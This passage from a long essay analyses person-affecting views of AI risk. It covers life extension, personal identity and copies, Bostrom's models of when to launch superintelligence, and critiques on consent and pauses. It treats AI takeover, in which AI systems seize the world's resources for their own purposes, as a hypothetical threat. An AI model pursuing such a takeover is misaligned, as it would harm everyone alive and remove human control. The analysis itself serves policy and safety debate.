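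Lewis also gives priority to the worse off, so a year does more good in a short life than in a long one. A given number of years therefore does more good when more people share them. To support this, he imagines ten people who don't know which of them will exist. They can choose a world where one of them lives for 700 years or one where all ten live for 70. He thinks they would choose the second, because a certain 70 years is better than a one-in-ten chance of 700.

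The obvious objection is that the same reasoning seems to favour twenty people living for 35 years each, and eventually billions living for a fraction of a second. Lewis replies that very short lives waste childhood, which is largely an investment in later life, and miss the things that adults can enjoy and children can't. He expects each further decade after a certain age to add less, partly because people do the things that matter most to them first. He tentatively suggests that the best lifespan may be a little shorter than the current one.

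Lewis admits that his argument fails if longer lives don't bring diminishing returns. He also says that life extension "seems a very good thing" if we care only about people who already exist. The argument from lost benefits counts only those people, so his argument doesn't reduce what the extra years are worth to them.

He does try to undermine the assumption itself. Suppose the first of three possible worlds contains Ann with two units of well-being and Ben with one, the second contains Ben with two and Cal with one, and the third contains Cal with two and Ann with one. If we compare worlds by considering only the people who exist in both, the second is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the first is better than the third. A circular ranking can't guide decisions. But a view that counts only people alive now avoids this particular circle, because it counts the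 same people in every comparison.

Lewis's argument is about what to do with the benefits of aligned AI once we have them, so it gives us no reason to mind less about losing them to a takeover. He objects that long-lived people would take up years that new people could have had, but if AI systems seized the world's resources for their own purposes, neither group would have those years.

### How much worse than losing 40 years

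The table shows how this section's assumptions change the loss to someone who dies in a takeover. The second column compares that loss with the loss of 40 ordinary years, assuming aligned AI would certainly have delivered the benefits. The third makes the same comparison for a 50% chance of the benefits. The last column again assumes the benefits were certain, and compares the loss to a survivor who lives out an ordinary 40 years with the loss to someone who dies.

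| Assumption | Times as bad as losing 40 years | With a 50% chance of the benefits | Survivor's loss as a share of a victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now | 70 | 35.5 | 99% |
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 35 | 18 | 97% |
| Each extra year adds less (gamma 0.26) | 14 | 7.4 | 93% |
| Life becomes worthless after 200 years | 5 | 3 | 80% |
| Years beyond the first 40 worth a tenth | 4.4 | 2.7 | 77% |
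| 3% discount rate, years twice as good | 2.9 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 3% discount rate, years twice as good, gamma 0.26 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 54% |
| 3% discount rate | 1.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Unlimited wealth for an average American, no extra years | 1.2 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Strict full cup, no gain in quality | 1 | 1 | none |

Boredom and diminishing value reduce the loss a good deal but leave it several times larger than the loss from an ordinary death. A 3% discount rate reduces it far more. It also makes the death toll matter more, because a takeover that killed no one would do 30% as much damage as one that killed everyone, rather than 97%. Someone who applies that rate to their own life should regard a takeover as somewhat worse than they would judge from its death toll alone, and someone who doesn't discount at all has reason to regard it as many times worse.

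## Whether today's people would still be the ones who gain

A life of 1,400 years benefits someone alive today only if it remains that person's life. After nine centuries, a person might remember almost nothing of being 30 and care about none of the same things. If the person living in the later centuries is in effect someone new, a view that counts only existing people gives no reason to count the benefits of those centuries.

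Glannon (2002) concluded in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* that lives much longer than today's would be undesirable. According to Harris's summary in *A Response to Walter Glannon* (2002), Glannon argued that a longer biological life would not bring an equally long psychological life, and that beyond a certain point the person could lose their identity. Whether this loss would matter depends on what makes survival worth having.

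### What matters in survival

On the traditional view, I have a special reason to care about a future person because that person will be me. Parfit rejected this view with a thought experiment that McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. One of three identical triplets has a fatally injured body, while his brothers have working bodies but have lost the upper halves of their brains. A surgeon transplants one of his cerebral hemispheres into each brother. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, so he would have survived if just one transplant had worked. When both work, there are two people, and he can't be both of them. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist but keeps most of what matters in survival, because one successful transplant would have preserved it and a second can't undo that.

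If so, the ties that normally come with identity matter, rather than identity itself. Psychological connectedness consists of direct ties, such as remembering an earlier experience or keeping a belief or a character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these ties. A woman of 90 may have forgotten being 10 but remember being 50, when she still remembered being 10. She is continuous with the child even if few ties connect them directly.

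The difference between these views hardly matters over 40 years, but it could determine how much 1,400 years are worth. Someone who thinks an unbroken chain of ties to their future self is enough can care about their nine-hundredth year as much as next year, while someone who thinks the ties must be direct, or that the chain weakens with every link, can't care about that distant year as much.

McMahan thinks a person's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly the person is tied to the later self who would receive it. He uses this to explain why the death of a fetus is a much smaller misfortune than the death of a young adult, although the fetus loses more years. On this view, if life extension let someone alive now reach 2900, a good year then would matter less to them now than an equally good year in 2030.

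### The weak and the strong thesis

Gustafsson and Kosonen ask whether a person's own far future, which they define as everything after the next 100 years, could matter more to them than their near future. Their weak thesis holds for a person if our acts affect that person's expected well-being mostly through the far future. The strong thesis holds if the far future matters overwhelmingly more. By their test, a technology would support the weak thesis if it let someone expect more years of life after the next century than within it. It would support the strong thesis if it let them expect 10,000 times as many, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

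The 8% threshold for anti-ageing medicine comes from this comparison. Someone with a life expectancy of 770 years can expect to live about 93.7 of the next 100 years and 675.5 years after that. Without the medicine they can expect 50 years, all within the century. If q is the chance that the medicine works for them, the later years outweigh the earlier ones when

675.5q > 93.7q + 50(1 − q)

which is true once q passes 8%. With the standard figures of 1,400 and 40 years, the threshold falls to about 3%.

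The strong thesis is far from holding. Even with the standard figures and medicine that was certain to work, there would be only 13 or 14 later years for every earlier one. A ratio of 10,000 requires a life expectancy of just over a million years, which means a yearly risk of death of about one in a million. If the medicine had only a 10% chance of working, life expectancy would have to reach 5.5 million years if the medicine worked.

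Cryonics, the storage of a dead person's brain at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving it later, might preserve some people until treatment exists. It doesn't solve the problem, because an accident could still destroy the brain after revival. Cryonics might also erase a person's memories. That person would then not survive in the way that matters on a psychological view, though they might on a view that requires only the same living brain.

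### One very long simulated life

Uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer, could remove the limit that accidents place on a life. Bostrom mentions that uploading with regular backup copies could allow lives vastly longer than 1,400 years, but he leaves it out of his calculations.

But a simulation that runs for a million years has a million years in which to change. Gustafsson and Kosonen suppose that each year's self keeps a fraction w of the psychology of the year before, and that these fractions multiply along the chain. If w is 0.99, the person ten years from now counts for 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90%. Adding up the weights gives the value of an endless life in present-weighted years:

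w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w)

At w = 0.99, the sum is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 years. At w = 0.95, it is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 years. The table shows the standard figures with the same weights applied, if every year is equally good.

| Psychology kept each year | Endless life | 40 years | 1,400 years | 1,400 years compared with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 16.6 | 19 | 1.1 times |
| 99% | 99 | 32.8 | 99 | 3 times |
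| 99.9% | 999 | 39.2 | 753 | 19 times |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 40 | 1,399 | 35 times |

If a person keeps 99% of their psychology each year, 63 of the 99 years fall within the next century, so even an endless life would not support the weak thesis. The weak thesis would require keeping about 99.3% each year, and the strong thesis 99.9999%.

Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that simulated people would choose to keep so much. Each year's self has a selfish reason to want the next year's self to remember it, but no selfish reason to want that self to remember earlier selves. Old memories would take up computer memory that newer knowledge could use. They note that rising well-being might make up for the fading, but it would have to rise quickly. At w = 0.99, well-being would need to grow by just over 1% a year, which would make a year of life about 23,000 times as good after a thousand years.

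The arithmetic resembles ordinary time preference, but the reason for the weights is different. Someone who knows on Monday that they will lose many memories on Thursday has a reason to care less about Friday than about Wednesday. The two extra days alone would not give them that reason.

Nobody has measured w, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. If people kept 95% of their psychology each year, a 70-year-old would have only 8% of the psychology they had at 20, which seems too low for most people. At 99%, they would have 61%. The loss may not compound this way, since people often keep their native language, temperament and a few vivid memories for life. If a tenth of someone's psychology never faded and the rest faded at 1% a year, 1,400 years would be worth about 229 present-weighted years, nearly seven times as much as the next 40 years.

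### Survivors and their later selves

If people's ties to their future selves fade, a takeover that kills no one seems at first much less serious. Suppose w is 0.95, so each year counts 5% less than the one before. A woman of 33 survives a takeover, lives another 40 years and dies without life extension. Judged by her interests at 33, she loses only about 2.4 present-weighted years, because she would have changed so much by the time the extra centuries began.

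At 73, however, those centuries are worth about 19 years to her. McMahan allows that interests a person will have later can count. He thinks this explains, in some cases, why it is wrong to injure a fetus that has hardly any interest in its own future. By the same reasoning, the woman's loss when she dies at 73 counts, and it is as large as the loss to someone killed at 33, even though she has had 40 more years of life.

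Counting interests as they arise has an awkward result, which the philosopher Tim Campbell pointed out. Suppose we can choose between three outcomes:

- Alex dies as a newborn and Ben dies at 80.
- Alex dies at 30 and Ben dies at 80.
- Alex dies at 70 and Ben dies as a newborn.

Comparing the three outcomes in pairs gives a circular ranking. The second seems better than the first, because Alex gains 30 years and Ben loses nothing. The third seems better than the second, because a 30-year-old has a strong interest in living to 70 and a newborn has almost no interest in living. But the first seems better than the third, because one newborn dies in either case and Ben would live longer than Alex.

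McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* accepts the circle and calls it harmless, since the same years can matter more in one comparison than in another. That is little help to a government that has to choose between several policies at once. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie notes that McMahan continues to rely on time-relative interests despite raising serious concerns about how much moral weight they carry.

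### Many copies of one person

Once engineers have scanned a brain, they can run more than one copy of the scan. If each copy has the ties to the original person that matter, that person has several futures at the same time, and we need a way to add up the benefits across them.

Suppose we can run one copy of a person for four good years or two copies for three good years each. If we add the years, two copies give the person six years and are the better choice. If we instead treat having two copies as an even chance of being either one, they are worth three years, and the single copy is better.

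Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for adding up the good years that a person's copies live. They compare one copy that lives four years with two copies that live three years each, using a third option in which one copy lives four years and another lives one. The third option is at least as good for the original person as one copy with four years, because an extra good year for a second copy can't make the result worse for that person. Two copies with three years each are better still, because the first copy loses one year and the second gains two. So two copies with three years each are better than one with four.

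The argument has an unwelcome implication, which its proponents accept. For any number of copies of a person with excellent lives, some larger number of copies with lives barely worth living would be better for that person.

Copying avoids the limit that fading puts on the value of a single life. At w = 0.95, a copy is worth only 19 years however long it runs. But engineers could keep the original scan and start new copies from it centuries later, with the scanned person's memories intact. About 10,000 such copies, all started more than a century from now, would satisfy the strong thesis if they were certain to run. If the chance that they would run were 1%, it would take roughly a million.

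People would have some motive to make copies of themselves. Each copy could in turn gain more future for itself by making further copies, so Gustafsson and Kosonen expect the number of copies to grow very quickly and everyone to compete for computing power. They suggest that copies might avoid this competition by regularly merging their memories and dividing again, so that each copy's future would largely be the others' future too.

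In 2019, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that possibilities like these undermine the common belief that the far future matters little on person-affecting views that count only necessary people, those who will exist whatever we choose. He said this belief assumes that the far future won't contain a vast population of necessary people.

The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and the galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars. With radical life extension, people alive today might live long enough to use some of that energy. They could also think faster, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year. And if every mind produced by dividing a living person counts as someone who already exists, the number of existing people can keep growing. The stakes for existing people could then be astronomical, which would bring a person-affecting ranking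 of risks much closer to a longtermist one. But this would happen only if much of the future population consisted of minds derived from people alive today. If it were made up of newly designed minds instead, existing people would gain nothing.

### Whether division is death

On one view of identity, a person who will later divide was two people all along, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. Both existed before the division, so both count among the people alive today. On a rival view, a person survives only if exactly one later person continues their psychology. Division would then end the original person and create new people, so the stakes for people alive today would be about the same as without division.

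Parfit's example makes it hard to rely much on the rival view. Even if division ends a person's existence, it doesn't follow that it is as bad for them as death. Anyone who thinks it is would have to say that the triplet loses everything when both transplants succeed but would have kept everything if one had failed.

This defence works for divided brains but may not work for scanned ones. McMahan agrees with Parfit about the triplet, but he thinks memories tie a person to a later self only if the same functioning brain matter carries them. If a machine destroyed his body and built a perfect replica, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. On his view, uploading a person and destroying the original would kill them and leave a successor.

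In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 40% were inclined to think that a teletransporter which rebuilds a person from new matter kills the traveller, 35% that the traveller survives, and the rest gave other answers. Someone who put the chance that copies preserve what matters at 35% would cut the stakes to about a third, which would still be astronomical. Gustafsson and Kosonen handle such doubts this way, weighting each view by its probability. They acknowledge that this requires comparing amounts of value across theories that may have no common scale.

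### Unconscious copies and long odds

A simulation of a person's brain might behave exactly like that person and feel nothing. If well-being consists of experiences, as many utilitarians think, such a simulation would have no well-being, and the person would gain nothing from it, no matter how many copies were run.

Gustafsson and Kosonen describe two ways around parts of this problem. The philosopher Barry Dainton suggests that surgeons could replace a brain bit by bit with electronic parts that do the same work, so that the stream of consciousness never breaks. That might carry a person's consciousness over to a computer, but only if computers can be conscious. The other way is to copy people as living human beings. Surgeons might split a brain, put the halves into two bodies, and complete each half with a replica of the missing one. Biological copies wouldn't depend on computers being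 conscious, but they would need food and living space, so there would probably be far fewer of them.

The astronomical figures also depend on multiplying huge gains by small chances. If the most a person can gain is 1,360 years, a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds about 43 seconds to their expected life. If copying raises the possible gain to 10 trillion years, the same chance adds 10,000 years. Someone who only maximised their expected years should then give up their 40 ordinary years for that chance, even though they would almost certainly die at once.

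Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that a clever trader can exploit people who depart from expected utility theory by leading them through a series of exchanges that leaves them worse off for certain. This is a reason to keep the theory, but the theory doesn't require every year to count equally. On Bostrom's medium curve for the diminishing value of extra years, the gamble is worth only about a quarter as much as the 40 years. A large enough prize would still make the gamble worth more than the 40 years, because the curve has no ceiling, but no prize would be large enough if the curve had a low enough ceiling.

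The argument from lost benefits doesn't need such odds. If a person's ties to their later self don't fade, a 3% chance of an ordinary biological life of 1,400 years is worth at least as much to them as the 40 years they already expect.

### Waiting to find out

One critic of Gustafsson and Kosonen objects that even if they are right, people can put off acting on their conclusion. Each of us will learn within an ordinary lifetime whether we are going to live for centuries, and we need to make hardly any decisions about our nine-hundredth year before then. Waiting does little harm, whereas someone who planned for a thousand years and died at 80 would have wasted part of their life.

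The critic makes an exception for harms that can't be undone, namely death and injuries that destroy memory or personality. A lasting takeover belongs with these because it could come before people found out whether they would have lived for centuries, and those it killed or shut out of treatment could no longer prevent it. Bostrom likewise finds that once life after superintelligence is long or good enough, the chance of reaching it matters most.

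The critic also doubts that preserving this chance deserves credit for all the centuries of life that might follow. Those centuries also depend on the medicine working and people receiving it, just as a month's food keeps someone alive for decades only if they keep eating afterwards. But multiplying the benefits by q, the chance that they would have arrived without a takeover, already accounts for the possibility that these conditions won't be met.

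The objection is a good reason not to plan the later centuries now. A 30-year-old doesn't need to save for the year 2900, but does have a reason to care whether anyone will be able to treat ageing in 2060.

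## Why the same benefits are also a reason to build AI sooner

Someone who hopes to have their ageing treated in 2060 could miss out because an AI takeover stops the treatment from ever existing, or because they die before it is available. The more the treatment is worth, the more they lose in either case.

About 62 million people die every year, and those who die before advanced AI is built miss its benefits. Anyone who counts these lost benefits as a reason to prevent a takeover must therefore also count them as a reason to build AI sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs the two reasons for people alive today and finds that it is often better to hurry. This dismayed some readers who knew him for his earlier warnings about AI.

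### The go/no-go test

Bostrom compares humanity, in deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents sometimes make, is wrong because people who refuse to play Russian roulette stay alive, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

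In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. A successful launch would give people 35 times as many years as they have left now, so anything over a one in 35 chance of success is enough.

The largest acceptable risk is lower if the benefit is smaller. It is 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, and 67% if each of those 60 years would also be twice as good as a year now.

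The threshold also falls if superintelligence might spare everyone but fail to stop ageing. Suppose it has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years if it doesn't kill them, and otherwise leaves them with 40. Survivors of the launch can then expect 176 years on average, and the threshold is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the threshold is 25%. The test therefore depends on the same doubtful assumptions about medicine as the argument from lost benefits. Someone who rejects 97% as an acceptable risk because they find radical life extension far-fetched must also reject the claim that a takeover is 35 times as bad as losing 40 years.

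### How long to wait

A risk below the threshold makes launching now better than never launching, but waiting for a safer launch may be better still. To find the best time, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at a fixed rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

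years, where

- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone;
- m₀ is the chance of dying in a given year before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%;
- m₁ is the chance of dying in a given year after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%;
- r measures how fast the risk falls. If research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

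Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so r is 0.105. If the starting risk is 20%, the bracket is about 1.07 and the best wait is eight months. If the starting risk is 50%, the bracket is about 2.68 and the best wait is 9.4 years. On the model's assumptions, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during that wait. Waiting would still raise average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, because it would greatly reduce the chance of a fatal launch.

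In both cases, the launch happens when the remaining risk falls to 18.6%. The formula in effect sets a level of risk at which to stop waiting, and the starting risk determines only how long it takes to get there. One commenter feared that people who recalculated every year would always find they should wait another three years, and so never launch. That doesn't happen in this model, because the level stays the same and each year of progress shortens the remaining wait by a year.

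Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom finds that people should wait 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, since most of the danger will soon be gone. If it removes only 0.1% a year, they should launch at once, because they would die long before waiting made much difference. This second result is hard to accept for anyone who cares about what happens after they die, because the model does not count later generations, who might inherit a safe technology after centuries of slow work.

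### Impatience, better years and caution

Bostrom calculates these waiting times by valuing every year of life equally. The table shows how they change when he values some years more than others and keeps safety progress at 10% a year.

| How people value their years | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
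| 3% discount rate | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, years after launch twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds less (gamma 0.26) | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A higher discount rate lengthens the wait before launching AI, because impatient people have less to gain from the launch and so take more care not to die from it. But if life after the launch would also be much better, impatience can shorten the wait, because people want the better life to start soon. At a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if the years before and after the launch are equally good. If the years after the launch are twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

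Diminishing value makes people only slightly more careful. Even with the assumptions in the last row, those who start with a risk of 20% or more would launch while it was still about 18% to 22%. By comparison, the most cautious people in Jones's model would accept a risk of about 25% to double their life expectancy.

Raising the number of years of life that people could gain from AI soon stops affecting how long they should wait to build it, because they then want the best chance of getting those years. If they could gain 14,000 years instead of 1,400, they would lose ten times as much in a takeover, but also ten times as much by dying during the wait.

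### The old, the sick and the poor

No single AI launch date suits everyone. A healthy teenager can wait 20 years for a safer launch, but most 85-year-olds would die before it happened. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose from a risky early launch and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that a society that gives extra weight to the worse off should launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

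Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait on average, even though their populations are younger, because higher death rates more than offset the difference in age. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left.

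It is less clear that the old are worse off than the young, because they have less time left but have already lived longer. Bostrom imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because she has lived fewer years so far, since either of them would die at 30 without it. On his view, having already lived a long time doesn't by itself weaken an old person's claim. Someone who thinks everyone should first get about 70 years would disagree, and would want to launch later to protect the young.

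People also care about their relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but the grandchildren might want an earlier launch for her sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Pausing just before the launch

The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Researchers can't test the safety of a system that doesn't exist yet, so Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come once they have built a system that is ready to launch. They could then study its behaviour under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow after they had made the easy gains.

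In Bostrom's main example, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by nearly half in those first 16 months. If the system is ready today and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, he finds that the best pause lasts exactly those 16 months. At 5% it lasts under four months, and at 80% a little over six years.

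If the system is still five years away and people can speed up its development, doing so is the best policy in the model for many levels of starting risk. For example, if the starting risk is 20% or 50% and safety research removes 5% of the risk a year in the meantime, the best policy is to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

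This advice depends on rates of progress that he made up as an illustration. If the most useful safety work needed years of theory first, hurrying would lose the most important progress. Developers would also have to recognise that they had reached the last safe moment to stop, and be willing to stop even though they had a very valuable product.

A fixed pause also doesn't account for what the people in charge might learn during it. In another version of Bostrom's analysis, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and periodic tests give imperfect warnings. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch sooner after good results and keep working after bad ones. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, this policy doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens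 the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests help only if the people in charge are prepared to act on the results.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

Bostrom gives waiting times, but the expected loss from a one-year delay follows from the same figures. If the extinction risk is 20%, the average person can expect 1,120 years from an immediate launch. A one-year delay gives them a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which is an expected loss of 28 years. They also get to live an ordinary year before the launch, so the net loss is 27 years. Each percentage point of extinction risk reduces their life expectancy by 14 years, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 27/14, or about 1.9 percentage points.

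That estimate of the loss is too high for a short delay. A constant 2.5% death rate gives people 40 years on average, but real death rates aren't constant. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged, and very few of them will die next year. With 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people, the actual rate is about 0.76% a year, less than a third of the rate in the model. Bostrom doesn't adjust for this. If we redo the calculation with a 0.76% chance of dying, the loss is 8.5 years instead of 28, or 7.5 after subtracting the ordinary year. A year's delay then has to cut the risk by only about 0.5 percentage points to make up for the loss.

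| Risk if launched now | Cut needed for a year's delay, 2.5% death rate | Cut needed, 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

In the model, when the risk is 5%, delaying launch by a year is worthwhile only if research during that year removes nearly half of the remaining danger, which is why launching at once is the better choice. With the actual death rate, removing about an eighth would be enough to justify the delay.

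The correction also changes the waiting times. For a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, a constant death rate of 0.76% would make the best wait about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is too long, because today's people will die at a higher rate as they age. But even if their death rate were 1%, the best wait would be between eight and nine years. So the model's result that it is best to launch almost immediately at a 20% risk comes largely from spreading deaths evenly over people's lives.

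People choosing for themselves would differ in ways that an average doesn't show. If the launch carries a 20% risk, a frail person with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept a year's delay only if it cuts that risk by about eight percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old should accept the delay for any cut, because their chance of dying is already about as low as the model assumes everyone's would be after the launch.

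Delay does even less harm if AI might not extend lives. People who die during the wait would lose only a chance at treatment that might never have come, whereas extinction would also take the rest of everyone else's normal lifespan. But waiting exposes people to dangers that aligned AI might have reduced, such as war and engineered diseases. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply as AI approaches this level, they are more likely to rise than fall, because AI could help people make weapons faster than it could get new medicines through trials.

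Far fewer people would die during a delay if researchers found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safe launch, and fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at today's rate. One critic complained that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating its probability, although it could change his conclusions more than anything else. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late, if at all. Other readers proposed preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime. Bostrom thought existing methods might work, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

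### Killing 97% of people to save 3%

Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also represent the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of the world's population so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would pass the go/no-go test. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, but the critic argued that it is better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the surviving 3% could still have descendants and carry on what people value.

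Bostrom replied that the test shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. It ignores fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, so he went on to more complex models. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery might give everyone an equal chance, but it would leave some people dead and others with a thousand years, an inequality that many people would mind.

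The distinction between killing people and letting them die doesn't help the developers much, since they would be launching the system themselves. Bostrom's point about unequal outcomes is stronger, but it does not answer the critic's objection about descendants. The same objection applies to the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress reduces it by 5% a year, the best time to launch on Bostrom's assumptions is when the risk is still 32%. Waiting 40 years would lower the risk to about 6%, but this safer course scores worse in the model because 63% of today's people would have died by then.

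Even a little concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In the earlier case with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, that would lengthen the wait from 9.4 to nearly 20 years and reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Near the best launch date, people lose few expected years by waiting longer, so those who care only slightly about the future can make it much safer by waiting.

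### Children, posterity and consent

Many people alive today care about the future. They want their children to have families and humanity to continue. If people's good includes getting what they want, extinction harms them beyond the years of life it takes away, even on a view that gives no weight to the unborn. The short commentary *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* describes the neglect of this harm and of futures worse than extinction as the paper's two biggest weaknesses.

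Bostrom has replied that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on storing nuclear waste safely and preventing climate change than on services for the living, and they leave large debts to their successors. His critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring at all. The critic argued that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. A model that counts only the length and quality of present lives cannot account for that reaction.

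In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related complaint about what people would choose for themselves. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but few people would accept the coin toss, which suggests that many are very unwilling to gamble with their lives. One could reply that they haven't thought it through and would agree with Bostrom's figures if they did. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes the kind that gives people life extension in exchange for a 95% chance that everyone dies.

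He also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without people's informed consent. Requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may go too far, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He considers Bostrom's silence about consent elitist. It also leaves a gap in the surgery analogy, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and launching superintelligence would mean operating on everyone at once, including people who are young and healthy.

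A defender of an early launch could say that people dying of old age haven't consented to a delay either. How strong their complaint is compared with that of healthy people put at risk by a launch depends on whether stopping a cure is as bad as imposing a risk of death. If our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to help them, imposing the risk is much worse, and the healthy have the stronger complaint. Someone who only compares outcomes would want to know how many people are in each group.

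Häggström is also unhappy that Bostrom published this analysis first and left future generations for later work. He worries that policymakers will take its conclusions literally, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom told another critic that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a single theory, and that he had done the same in earlier papers for a view that gives future people full weight. The paper states that it considers only existing people and that its models alone don't support any particular policy. But Bostrom leaves the restriction out of his surgery analogy and nautical slogan, which readers are more likely to remember.

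### A slowdown of two years

Suppose the leading AI developers agreed to slow down so that superintelligence arrived two years later. About 124 million people would die in those two years. If safety research removed 10% of the remaining takeover risk each year, a 20% risk would fall to 16.2%. That would prevent about 310 million deaths in expectation, two and a half times the number of people who would die during the delay. Starting from a 5% risk, it would prevent about 78 million, fewer than would die during the delay.

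The table shows the same comparison in years of life, using Bostrom's death rate and then the actual one.

| Risk without the slowdown | Risk after it | Change in life expectancy, 2.5% death rate | Change, 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | −50 years | −5 years |
| 20% | 16.2% | −2 years | +38 years |
| 50% | 40.5% | +94 years | +122 years |

A two-year slowdown is therefore worthwhile even for someone who counts only existing people, if the risk is 20% or more and the extra time makes AI safer at this rate. If the slowdown didn't make AI any safer, people would lose about 15 years of life expectancy at a 20% risk with the actual death rate. That is about 1% of what they could otherwise expect, and less than they would gain if the slowdown did make AI safer at this rate.

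Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of a takeover, and a slowdown might also have side effects that increase that risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making AI advance dangerously fast afterward. A temporary ban could become permanent, perhaps because the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. But calls for a pause could help safety even if they failed, for example by increasing funding for research.

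Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, since this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But when he wrote the paper, he put that lead at a few months at most, so a two-year slowdown would need several companies, and probably more than one government, to take part. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

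Governments would also have to decide when to start a pause. On his illustrative figures, 16 months of research on a finished system would remove nearly half of the risk, while the same time spent earlier, when research cuts the risk by 10% a year, would remove about an eighth. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to pause again later. But if governments wait for the ideal moment, a system may be in use before their inspectors have agreed on what to look for.

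## How the ranking of AI risks changes

For someone who counts only people alive today, the lost benefits of AI change how a takeover compares with some other bad outcomes, but not with all of them. Governments that slow AI down to avoid a takeover still face these other risks. Someone might use AI to design a deadly virus, a dictator might use it to stay in power permanently, or a temporary ban on AI might never end.

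### Five outcomes

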